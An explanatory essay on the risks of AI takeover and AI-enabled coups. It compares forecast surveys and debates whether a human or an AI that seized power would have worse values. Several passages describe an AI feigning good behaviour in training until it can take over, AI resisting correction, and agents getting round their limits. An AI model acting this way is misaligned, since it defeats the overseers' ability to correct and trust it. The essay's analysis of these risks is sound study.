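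The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten to stay about the same. Neither forecast implies that a new autocracy would be permanent, and most past autocracies were not.

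### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, a category that includes both human extinction and disasters that people might survive. DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

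For extinction alone, Saeri and colleagues cite a probability of roughly 3% this century, from a 2022 forecasting competition called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. LEAP surveyed experts on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimates are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow.

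Fewer people have estimated the chance of takeover itself. Davidson told AXRP that he also put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much more pessimistic. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the chance of the kind of good future he hopes for at 25% to 30%. By default, he expects AI to take over and humans to die out.

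The Delphi panel also put the likelihood of harm from misaligned AI at 9% with practical precautions. That is eight percentage points lower than without them, which implies an estimate of about 17% without precautions.

| Event | Source and date of estimate | Time span | Conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup, mainly in the US | Davidson, in Cognitive Revolution, July 2025 | 30 years | None stated | About 10% |
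| AI-enabled coup in the US | Davidson, on AXRP, August 2025 | None stated | None stated | About 10% |
| Totalitarian world government that lasts 1,000 years or more | Caplan, 2008 | Begins within 1,000 years | None | 5% |
| Two more large democracies become authoritarian | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | By 2040 | Rapid AI progress | About 25% |
| Power centralization causes at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | By late 2030 | No new precautions / practical precautions | 18% / 11% |
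| Misaligned AI causes harm on the same scale | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | By late 2030 | No new precautions / practical precautions | About 17% / 9% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | By 2100 | Slow / rapid AI progress | 2% / 10% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2022 tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | This century | None stated | About 3% |
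| Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 survey | Long run | None stated | 5% |
| AI takeover | Davidson, on AXRP, August 2025 | None stated | None stated | About 10% |
| A good future | Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez, September 2025 | None stated | None stated | 25–30% |

### How much the definition matters

The same experts can give very different probabilities for milder and more severe events. The median LEAP expert sees a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then, the median is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

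LEAP's answers also cast some doubt on the Delphi study's figures. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at no more than about 25% by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" alone at 21.5%, nearly as high, although its threshold was higher in most respects. Part of the gap may be because the Delphi study included damage that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Another part may be because the Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 41%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10%.

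None of the rows gives the probability of value-empty optimization, because AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without it. LEAP's question about AI-related deaths covers both disasters caused by misaligned AI and disasters that people cause deliberately with AI, so some of its 10% reflects human misuse.

A coup wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophic value failure either. The future would lose most of its value only if the new rulers stayed in power, prevailed over the rest of the world and ruled badly. Caplan's definition includes the first two conditions, which partly explains his low probability.

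### Putting estimates on the same time span

We can compare a 30-year risk with a 10-year risk if we assume the risk is the same every year. Davidson's 10% means a 90% chance of no coup in 30 years, so the chance of no coup in a single year is the thirtieth root of 0.9.

Risk per year = 1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%

Risk over 10 years = 1 − 0.9^(10/30) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

A 10% risk over 30 years is about 0.33% a year, or 1.7% over five years. Simple division gives a close approximation here only because the risk is small. The five-year figure is less than a tenth of the Delphi panel's 18% for power centralization over about the same length of time. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years comes to about 0.005% a year, or 0.15% over 30 years.

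The yearly risk from AI probably isn't constant. Davidson told Cognitive Revolution that he expects the danger to pass. Once AI runs the economy, the government and the army, he thinks AI systems built to preserve the balance of power could nearly eliminate the risk of a coup. If the whole 10% fell within one decade, the risk would be about 1% a year in that decade and zero in the other two. Converting forecasts to a constant yearly risk helps check whether they are roughly consistent, but it doesn't show how dangerous the next ten years are.

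If AI progress is rapid, the LEAP experts' answers suggest a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% for the rest of the century. Applying the average for the whole century to the 2030s would give a lower risk for that decade than their answers suggest.

### What each estimate assumes

LEAP's 10% risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 applies only if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Someone who sees a 25% chance of such rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, which carries a 2% risk, should put the overall risk at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Quoting the 10% without its condition would more than double that person's estimate.

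*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario described AI that had matched humans in general or come close. The institute describes the slow scenario in its 2026 survey as one where AI is only a capable assistant. If respondents still pictured something stronger, their estimates for slow progress are too high for a world where AI disappoints.

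Many estimates also leave unclear whether the chance of a good future under human control already assumes that AI does what people want. Suppose that AI takes over in 20 of 100 possible futures, a human tyrant takes over in 8, and neither happens in the other 72. Tyranny then has an 8% chance overall, but a 10% chance among the 80 futures where humans keep control. An optimist might say that human rule goes well 90% of the time, while a pessimist who agrees about all 100 futures puts the chance of a good outcome at 72%. The 90% figure assumes that humans have solved alignment, or at least have not lost power to AI. An attempt to keep humans in charge can fail, so 90% overstates the chance that it leads to a good outcome.

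Kokotajlo's figure raises the same difficulty. He gives a 25% to 30% chance to a good future that includes international agreements on AI and a democratic process for deciding what values the most powerful systems should have. A future where AI perfectly obeyed a few executives would not qualify. The remaining 70% to 75% includes bad futures under human rule as well as AI takeover, so we can't treat it as his estimate of AI takeover alone.

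Davidson's two figures of 10% are easier to compare because they come from the same person. He counts the danger that AI is secretly misaligned among the reasons a coup might fail, so his coup estimate allows for some of the difficulty of alignment and doesn't assume that alignment succeeds. But the coup figure is for the United States, and he gave no place or time span for the other.

### What the numbers rest on

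Estimates of how likely tyranny is can start from history, since scholars have recorded hundreds of autocracies and coups. Davidson's 2% for a coup without AI is a guess, but it concerns a kind of event that has often happened. The other eight percentage points of his estimate come from his judgement of what AI would change, so history supports only about a fifth of the total.

There is much less evidence about totalitarianism than about autocracy in general. On Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. Military defeat ended Hitler's in less than 13 years, Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping loosened control after Mao died. Caplan asked whether their short duration was inherent or accidental. Three cases can't settle that, and none of them was a world government.

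Nobody can calculate a base rate for AI takeover, because no AI has ever taken over, so forecasters rely on theoretical arguments and on the behaviour of much weaker systems. Every estimate in the table predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack may have led some forecasters to raise their estimates, because the agents got so far without permission, or to lower them, because people stopped the agents and began to improve safeguards.

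Some respondents may also be unrepresentative. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study that danger for a living, and so to appear on lists of experts on it. Researchers who publish at AI conferences are less subject to this bias, but they may know little about how democracies fail. The Delphi panellists estimated the likelihood only of risks in their own areas of expertise, so the 18% for power centralization and the 17% for misaligned AI may come from largely different people. Every panellist could also choose three of the 24 risks as their main concerns. Power centralization was the second most popular choice, at 23.5%. Misaligned AI was not in the top five, but dangerous capabilities was, and that category includes some harm from misaligned systems.

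The two dangers have also received very different amounts of study. The same lead researcher has run the survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Davidson's estimate of an AI-enabled coup dates from 2025, when Hadshar still described the subject as neglected, and there are few independent estimates to check it against. Estimates of tyranny have had less scrutiny and are therefore more likely to change. They could move in either direction, since further study might reveal more ways for something to go wrong or expose weak steps in the argument.

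### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters might disagree because they have different information, expectations or values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions and classified 82% as contradictory. The disagreements arose mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect.

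The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures gradually, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that guaranteeing safety forever would require software that never contains an error, and that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. They disagree about whether countermeasures will be enough, so we could not learn who is right by polling their values.

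Two researchers might disagree about whether to fear tyrants or AI more. One expects developers to learn to make AI obedient but does not trust the people who will command it, while the other doubts that anyone will be able to command it. Better evidence about whether alignment methods work on more capable systems could change both their views.

The podcast study has limits. Its speakers are interview guests, and the AI models had to infer unstated premises in 76% of the arguments. Speakers left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, which may make disagreements about values harder to detect. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists, not people who fear tyrants with people who fear AI. Values probably matter more in the second comparison, since someone who considers a cruel dictatorship worse than extinction may worry more about tyranny even if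 they think the two are equally likely.

Experts may still disagree about the forecasts after months of discussion. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together on their disagreement but hardly converged.

### Which claims of similar likelihood hold up

Davidson's claim that AI takeover and an AI-enabled US coup are about equally likely is reasonable as one well-informed person's judgement. He has no good reason to think either is much likelier, but he hasn't measured both and found them equal. He wondered aloud whether to add together the company and government routes to a coup. Doing so could have nearly doubled his figure for a coup.

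The Delphi study supports a similar claim about serious harm before 2031. The panel's estimates for power centralization and misaligned AI differ by one percentage point without new precautions and by two with them. These gaps could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. But a loss of $100 billion counts as serious harm, so the study provides little evidence about permanent tyranny or a wasted galaxy.

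The estimates support taking both risks seriously if AI progresses fast, but they are too rough to support a plan that makes sense only if one risk is two or three times as likely as the other. They give even less support to the stronger claim that stable tyranny and value-empty optimization are about equally likely. Suppose each kind of takeover has a 10% chance, as Davidson estimates. If a tenth of the coups led to stable tyranny and half the AI takeovers led to value-empty optimization, tyranny would have a 1% chance and value-empty optimization 5%. If the shares were six tenths and two tenths instead, the chances would be 6% and 2%. The estimates in the table are consistent with both pairs of shares.

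## Whether a human or an AI that seized power would have worse values

The chance that a coup would end in permanent tyranny, or an AI takeover in a wasted galaxy, depends largely on what the new rulers want. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares the values of the two kinds of ruler. Davidson calls it a rough research note and says he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". If that is right, human takeover is the greater danger, since he puts the probability of each at about 10%.

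*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems start out with better characters than people, that the people who seize power are among the worst, and that an AI could seize power without having especially bad values. It also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human one. Much of the criticism appeared in the post's comments on the forum LessWrong.

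### How people and AI systems get their characters

Davidson argues that evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that growing up among other people only partly corrects this. He thinks people have become nicer because society punishes open selfishness, but nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts, so people can still benefit from subtler kinds of selfishness.

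Developers have much more control over an AI. It learns from human writing that includes plenty of selfishness and malice, but developers then reward it for answers that seem kind, honest and helpful, and they can monitor what it does and, to some extent, what it thinks. Davidson allows that they will sometimes reward bad conduct by accident, especially once an AI is clever enough to fool them about the quality of its work. But he expects them to reward good conduct far more often than evolution or society has rewarded it in humans.

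People did not evolve to be purely selfish, however. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that people often offer an even split. Another replies that offers vary between cultures and tend to be fairer in rich countries.

A more serious worry is that training rewards an AI for seeming nice. One critic compares Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to an actor playing a kind character, and says we don't know what the system behind the character would do with absolute power. A defender of Claude replies that if an actor never drops the part in any relevant situation, the part is simply who he is. That reply is reasonable for ordinary situations, but no AI has ever taken over the world, so good conduct elsewhere may not carry over. The defender also asks whether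 there is any evidence that Claude 3.5 would turn nasty if tricked into believing it ruled the world. The critic concedes that it probably wouldn't, but thinks an AI capable of ruling would be a very different system.

### How AI models and people play games

Researchers have compared AI models with people in simple games about sharing and cooperation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion collected four such studies, all of models released in 2024 or earlier.

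In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. GPT-3.5 divided the money more fairly than human participants did. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of these games, compared with about 37% for people.

Other models and versions of the game gave less favorable results. In repeated prisoner's dilemma games against opponents who betrayed them at random, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving of opponents who betrayed them less than 30% of the time. The newer Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. In another study, GPT-4 never cooperated again after an opponent betrayed it once.

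The remaining study had societies of AI agents play a donor game over several generations. In this game, a player can give up resources to help another and can see how others have recently behaved. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became reliably cooperative, especially when players could use their own resources to punish selfishness. GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative.

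The commenter guessed that Claude is more altruistic than the median Westerner and that most other models are about the same or a little worse. But the models could not spend the money, so they had nothing to gain or lose, whereas people who are generous give something up. The studies give Davidson only weak support. They suggest that a developer can produce a model that is nicer than most people, but also that models differ a great deal. Like most tests of character, they examined ordinary models and people, who may behave quite differently from a model or person that would seize power.

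### Judging only those who would seize power

Davidson therefore has to compare the values of the average AI that would seize power with those of the average human who would, rather than comparing the average AI with the average human. The selection effect is the difference in values between those that would seize power and the average of their kind, and it can reverse the result of the comparison.

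He shows this with a graph of two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values. The AI curve has a better average but is much wider, because we know little about what a future AI will want, whereas nearly all people care about things like friendship, love and games. If only those with values below some line seize power, the AIs below the line may be worse on average than the humans below it.

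Davidson's graph has no numbers, but invented ones make the effect easier to see. Suppose we score values so that the average human gets 0 and higher is better. Human scores have a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores average 0.5 with a spread of 2, and anyone with a score below −1 would seize power. For a bell curve, the average score below a line is

Average below the line = mean − spread × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (line − mean) / spread

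φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. The value of z is −1 for humans and (−1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.75 for AIs.

Humans who seize power: 0 − 1 × 0.24197 / 0.15866 ≈ −1.53

AIs that seize power: 0.5 − 2 × 0.30114 / 0.22663 ≈ −2.16

The AIs have the better average overall but the worse average among those that would seize power, entirely because their scores are more spread out. If AI scores had a spread of 1, as human scores do, the AIs below the line would average about −1.44, slightly better than the humans below it.

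The human spread describes how much real people differ from one another, while much of the AI spread reflects our ignorance about what training will produce. Better ways of finding out what an AI wants could reduce the AI spread. So if there is only one leading AI, the 23% below the line in this example is not a share of systems but our degree of belief that this AI would seize power.

### Disobedience without bad values

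Davidson drew the graph but says its line is "not quite the right way to think about it". Whether someone seizes power depends more on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom than on what they want for the long-term future. A person who cares only about results, even noble ones, has a reason to want control. An AI with good aims might likewise take over because it expects to do more good that way.

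In an AI, this restraint consists largely of corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction from people. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that training in corrigibility had failed. Davidson thinks it would be only moderate evidence that training in good values had failed too, because the two kinds of training may be hard for different reasons. For example, some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suspect that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent, since almost any aim gives it a reason to resist being changed. That difficulty needn't stop an AI from learning to care about people.

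The example can include this correction. Suppose a human or an AI seizes power when its restraint is too weak, whatever its values, and keep the chances of seizing power as they were, at about 16% for humans and 23% for AIs. Restraint and good values still tend to go together. A correlation of 1 would mean that knowing someone's restraint told us exactly how good their values were, and a correlation of 0 would mean it told us nothing. If the correlation is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs, the averages are

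Humans who seize power: 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 1.525 ≈ −1.22

AIs that seize power: 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 × 1.329 ≈ −0.30

The last number in each line is the ratio φ(z) / Φ(z) from the earlier calculation, which measures how strongly the takeover selects for weak restraint.

| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the whole group | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of seizing power | 16% | 23% |
| Average of those who seize power, if only bad values lead to takeover | −1.53 | −2.16 |
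| Average of those who seize power, if weak restraint leads to takeover | −1.22 | −0.30 |

The AIs have much better values on average, as Davidson leans towards concluding, but this result depends on correlations nobody has measured. If both correlations were 0.8, the AIs would average about −1.63 and again be worse. If the human correlation is 0.8, the AIs are better as long as theirs is below about 0.65. A high correlation for humans is plausible if mainly callous people are willing to seize a country, but some revolutionaries have done so for ideals they sincerely held. If both correlations were 0.3, humans would average −0.46, close to the AIs' −0.30.

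Comparing averages also leaves out the worst cases. Even with the favourable correlations, about 8% of the AIs that seize power would score below −3, compared with fewer than 1% of the humans, because the AIs' scores are still spread twice as widely. So someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst values, and who believes the AIs' spread is really that wide, might prefer the human ruler even though the humans' average is lower.

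It takes little to reverse the result, so it isn't surprising that readers of the same arguments disagree. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said people were reading the title as if it said "will be worse in expectation". After reading the text, the commenter thought human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty.

### What training on results might do to character

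The objection that bears most directly on the correlation came from a LessWrong commenter, evhub, who thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He guesses that alignment would have been easy enough if developers had kept to training on human writing, with a small amount of reward for good conduct. But he expected them to rely much more, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, on outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for getting the right result however it got there. When Davidson asked whether this would make a takeover worse or only more likely, evhub replied that it would do both, because the difficulty of alignment affects how bad an AI's values are as well as whether they lead it to take over.

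If a single cause ruins both an AI's restraint and its good values, the two are highly correlated and Davidson's correction helps much less. An AI that has learned to get results by any means may disregard people's instructions and their interests for the same reason. Another commenter accepted that outcome-based training makes alignment harder, but argued that developers can still shape an AI's values by choosing its training data.

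Davidson raises much the same problem himself. Because developers are running out of internet text, he expects much of future training to consist of tasks such as programming and AI research, scored by software. This would reward drives such as making progress minute by minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. These drives are useful in an engineer, but an AI guided only by them might run a galaxy efficiently to no purpose. He still expects some training in good conduct, so he thinks the resulting AI would waste large parts of the future but also create a lot of value. OpenAI's account of its 2026 training run, in which training reinforced some of the agents' attempts to get round their limits, suggests that his worry was justified.

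As a partial remedy, he suggests that a developer could train a programming AI inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes score it on how it treated them as well as on whether the program worked. Without such measures, he expects AI systems that counsel or teach people to get a lot of training in kindness, and those that do research, engineering or logistics to get little. This is unfortunate because an AI that runs laboratories and supply chains is probably better placed to seize power than one that counsels people.

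*Foom & Doom 2*, an online essay on why alignment is hard, is more pessimistic. It argues that today's models behave well because they learned by imitating people, and that future AI that learns mainly from reward would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. If so, the behaviour of current models is little evidence about the AI that might take over, and there is no reason to assume, as the example did, that AIs would have better values on average.

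Another commenter reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an AI smart enough to take over would behave perfectly during training whatever it wanted, because that is how it would survive until it had its chance. Training would then reward good and bad aims equally, so this commenter expects the resulting aims to be nearly random and a takeover to reveal nothing new about them. The argument shows that good behaviour in a very capable AI is weak evidence of good values. Concluding that its values are bad requires the further assumption that the AI acquired its aims before training on human writing and human approval could shape them, or despite that training.

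People choosing whether to work on alignment also face a narrower comparison than the one between human and AI takeovers in general. A commenter points out that this work matters most in worlds where alignment only just succeeds or only just fails. An AI that is only slightly misaligned is more likely than the typical misaligned AI to have kept some human values, so a narrow failure would be less bad than the average one.

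### Aims that people could not understand

Much of the spread in AI values comes from the possibility that an AI would want something quite alien. Davidson doubts that it would. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AI systems both learn, so an AI will care about things we can understand. He also thinks people will mostly succeed in steering it towards good ones.

Davidson claims that AI aims will be understandable. A commenter objected that goal misgeneralization is common in networks trained by reinforcement learning. Someone replied that this is slightly beside the point, because an aim can be understandable even if nobody wanted the AI to have it. The replier thought there was better evidence against Davidson in the fact that when researchers describe in plain language what part of a network does, and replace that part with something meant to do what the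 description says, the replacement doesn't work. The first commenter accepted the criticism, saying that in simple cases researchers can usually put the unintended aim into words, as with a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. The commenter expected this to become harder as systems grow more complex, but admitted that this was only an intuition.

Davidson also considers whether learning more about the world could change an AI's values beyond recognition. People a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and many of their descendants no longer believe it. He thinks this worry is exaggerated as a reason to prefer human rulers, because human values could change in the same way.

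However, an aim can be understandable and still worthless, such as making more paperclips. So even if Davidson is right that AI aims will make sense to us, his conclusion also requires them to be broadly good, and for that he relies on developers' success in training.

### Whether a human ruler would keep people alive

Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unintended aims might easily cause extinction, either as a goal or as a side effect.

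A second commenter answers that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors treated some people well because they needed them. Hitler, for example, protected the inner circle he depended on while he murdered millions of others. This commenter thinks that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with an AI or a person of his own design, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. Most brutal rulers are merely indifferent to other people's lives, as a paperclip maximizer is.

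The first commenter responded that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, such as love or obedience. Even a ruler who enjoys making people cower needs other people. The other side predicted that AI companions would be at least as satisfying, since developers could make them funnier, braver and friendlier than any human. Which of them is right depends on how much rulers would care that their admirers were human, and companion apps may provide some early evidence.

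Some people, including certain AI successionists, may not object to human extinction in itself. In Forethought's newsletter version of the note, Davidson cites a 2024 piece by Critch on views that could lead to this position. Such people are probably rare among the public but may be more common among those who build AI, a few of whom could be able to take over.

A human ruler might also leave most of the universe alone. One commenter argues that power-seekers can have terrible aims for the people around them but rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so distant places might turn out rather well. Another replies that people do have firm and sometimes ugly ideas about how everyone should live. A ruler determined to live as long as possible might send out machines to collect all the energy they could reach. It is unclear how common that ambition would be, but a ruler with AI advisers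 would at least hear of the option.

### Dark traits, revenge and cruelty

Davidson expects the people who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have the dark triad traits of narcissism, manipulativeness, and psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy and remorse. People differ greatly in how moral they are, so the distribution of human values may have a long tail of very bad ones, and seizing power may select strongly for people in that tail.

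*What is malevolence*, an essay on how common such traits are, gives some support for this. It argues that even if the people who control transformative AI were no more malevolent than the general population, there would be a nontrivial risk that one of them would behave malevolently. It also says people in positions of power are probably substantially more likely than others to do so.

Selection for bad values may be stronger when power is harder to take. Past dictators usually had to betray and kill rivals, which kept out most people with scruples. If AI made a coup easy, more ordinary opportunists might attempt one. Moving the line in the first calculation from −1 to 0, so that half of all humans would seize power, raises the average among those who would from −1.53 to −0.80. An AI-enabled coup could therefore be more likely than a traditional one but bring a less vicious person to power.

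Davidson argues that a ruler might behave better once he is secure. Many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, such as money or safety from rivals. A ruler who already has everything, and whom nobody can threaten, has less to gain from mistreating anyone. If he could use machines to make everyone prosperous while giving up almost nothing, even a slight preference for other people's happiness might be enough to make him do it.

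This argument doesn't apply to people who enjoy cruelty or want revenge, because they need no further reason to be cruel. A commenter lists many motives for cruelty, including spite, envy, religious dogma, ideas of justice and the wish to keep others in their place, and says that AI would probably lack most of them. Causing suffering doesn't help with most aims, so an AI would have little reason to do it. A human ruler who once hid his contempt because he needed allies could also stop hiding it once his power was secure.

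Davidson is probably right that deliberate cruelty is more likely from a human than from an AI. Evolution and human history have given people motives for cruelty, while an AI would have to pick them up by accident from human writing or training, or be given them by someone who wanted it to be cruel. An AI could still cause enormous suffering through indifference, for example by using pain to control its workers. The difference in motive matters most for the worst futures, in which someone deliberately creates as much suffering as possible.

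### Blunders

Davidson also thinks competence is "a very big deal". A human ruler might make a threat that leads to a disastrous war, or fail to see that a new invention could let almost anyone destroy civilization. An AI clever enough to seize the world would presumably avoid such mistakes.

Competence is an advantage, however, only if the ruler wants something good. A foolish tyrant may lose power or fail to carry out his worst plans, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would waste the galaxy more thoroughly the more competent it was. So the argument from blunders strengthens the case for AI rule if Davidson is right about AI values, and weakens it if he is wrong.

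He adds that a human who followed AI advice could avoid blunders equally well. Some rulers would not listen, especially narcissists who disliked being corrected. One commenter notes that any human who took over the world would rely on AI for much of his observing, deciding and acting. The more he relied on it to avoid mistakes, the more the outcome would depend on the AI's values as well as his own.

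## How much value would remain after each failure

Once someone has taken power, what matters is how much of the future's possible value they lose. A few people have estimated this in forum comments, a podcast and an essay, and all of them call their estimates rough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2023 that he had spent about one working day on the question. He guessed that all the people he would trust on it had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

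### The published guesses

In a debate prompted by Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that humans would achieve if they kept control. Barnett estimated that unaligned AI built tomorrow would be worth 15% as much as aligned AI built tomorrow, though he said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

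In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked others who work on alignment whether a misaligned AI would create a world that "rounds to zero". One commenter, apparently Greenblatt again, guessed that control by humanity as a whole would keep about two thirds of the value of a future that he controlled himself after careful thought, and that AI control would keep about a ninth. He called the numbers "incredibly unconfident".

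Greenblatt was more pessimistic about human control in a later conversation with Shlegeris, *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He guessed that if alignment succeeded, people stayed sane, and countries about as democratic as France controlled most of the universe's resources, the future would achieve 10% to 20% of the best possible value, on a scale where a paperclip maximizer scores zero.

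The lowest figures come from Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* ranks three kinds of future: an optimal world, in which the right values govern everything; a compromise world, in which a bargain among reasonable moral views does; and an unguided world, more like ours, in which nobody directs resources towards any particular moral aim. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise one. He expects an unguided world if humans keep control, so by his guesses that future would achieve less than 1% of the best possible value.

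| Future | Source | Value kept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Commenter replying to Neyman | About two thirds | The commenter's own control |
| AI control | Commenter replying to Neyman | About a ninth | The commenter's own control |
| AI takeover | Greenblatt, replying to Barnett | 10–30% | Human control |
| Unaligned AI, built now | Barnett | 15% | Aligned AI built now |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | Barnett | 25% | Aligned AI built now |
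| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | Barnett | 50% | Aligned AI built now |
| Democratic human control, alignment solved | Shlegeris and Greenblatt | 10–20% | Best possible future |
| Compromise world | Bentham's Bulldog | Below 10% | Optimal world |
| Unguided world | Bentham's Bulldog | Below 1% | Optimal world |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they measure value against different standards. Greenblatt's 10% to 30% is a share of what humans would achieve. If humans would achieve only 10% to 20% of the best possible value, as he later guessed, an AI takeover would achieve between 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and 6% (0.3 × 0.2) of the best possible value.

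The guesses differ less on the ratio of value under AI control to value under human control than on either value alone. The commenter's figures, a ninth for AI and two thirds for humans, imply that AI would achieve about 17% of the value humans would, which is close to Barnett's 15% and within Greenblatt's range. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because two of the three guesses probably come from the same person and Barnett had read Greenblatt's figures before giving his own.

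Nobody in the table gives a figure for stable tyranny. Bentham's Bulldog also gives none for misaligned AI, though he thinks putting it in charge would be extremely bad. His case for handing over power assumes AI systems that are aligned, coherent, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and tested on smaller decisions first. He expects a successful handover to lead to an optimal world if there are objective moral truths and a compromise world if there aren't. His low figure for human control therefore supports giving power to such systems, if they ever exist, but not to whichever AI could seize it.

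### Why the guesses differ

Much depends on whether the people in charge think carefully. The commenter in Neyman's thread expects that, under human control, more than half of the resources beyond our galaxy would be used in line with the conclusions of careful, fairly altruistic reflection. He argues that people naturally want to become wiser, and that those who don't reflect probably have little use for distant galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people could already ask philosophers how best to use their money and careers, but hardly anyone does. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. These examples involve busy people making small decisions. A government with centuries to plan and excellent AI advisers might do better, but it would have to want their advice, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it would.

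Shlegeris and Greenblatt both think the value of the future depends more on how people decide what to do with it than on who decides, though neither is confident in that ranking. If they are right, a dictator who reflected might produce a better future than a careless democracy would.

The guesses also depend on assumptions about digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to make up almost all future beings who can feel, and he fears that humans will neglect them as they have neglected others who seemed different. The commenter expects the welfare of minds that do the work to be a tiny fraction of the total good or bad, and thinks misaligned AI would probably treat them worse than humans would. They are largely talking about different minds. Most of the possible value would lie in minds created to enjoy life, and it is unclear how many of those either humans or a misaligned AI would create.

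Trade could save some of the value. If one group wants a comfortable life on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds, each can give up what it cares about less, and both get most of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a bargain in which humans keep the solar system and wise AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. But a lone tyrant or an AI that had defeated everyone would have no one left on Earth to bargain with.

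A misaligned AI might still engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, in which civilizations that can never exchange a message each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The commenter thinks perhaps half the value of a future under misaligned AI would come from such trade. Another participant replies that the AI might instead manipulate or threaten weaker civilizations, and that the harm could outweigh any good it did here. Nobody has observed such a trade, so this is the most speculative part of the estimates. The commenter's estimates of two thirds and one ninth leave it out.

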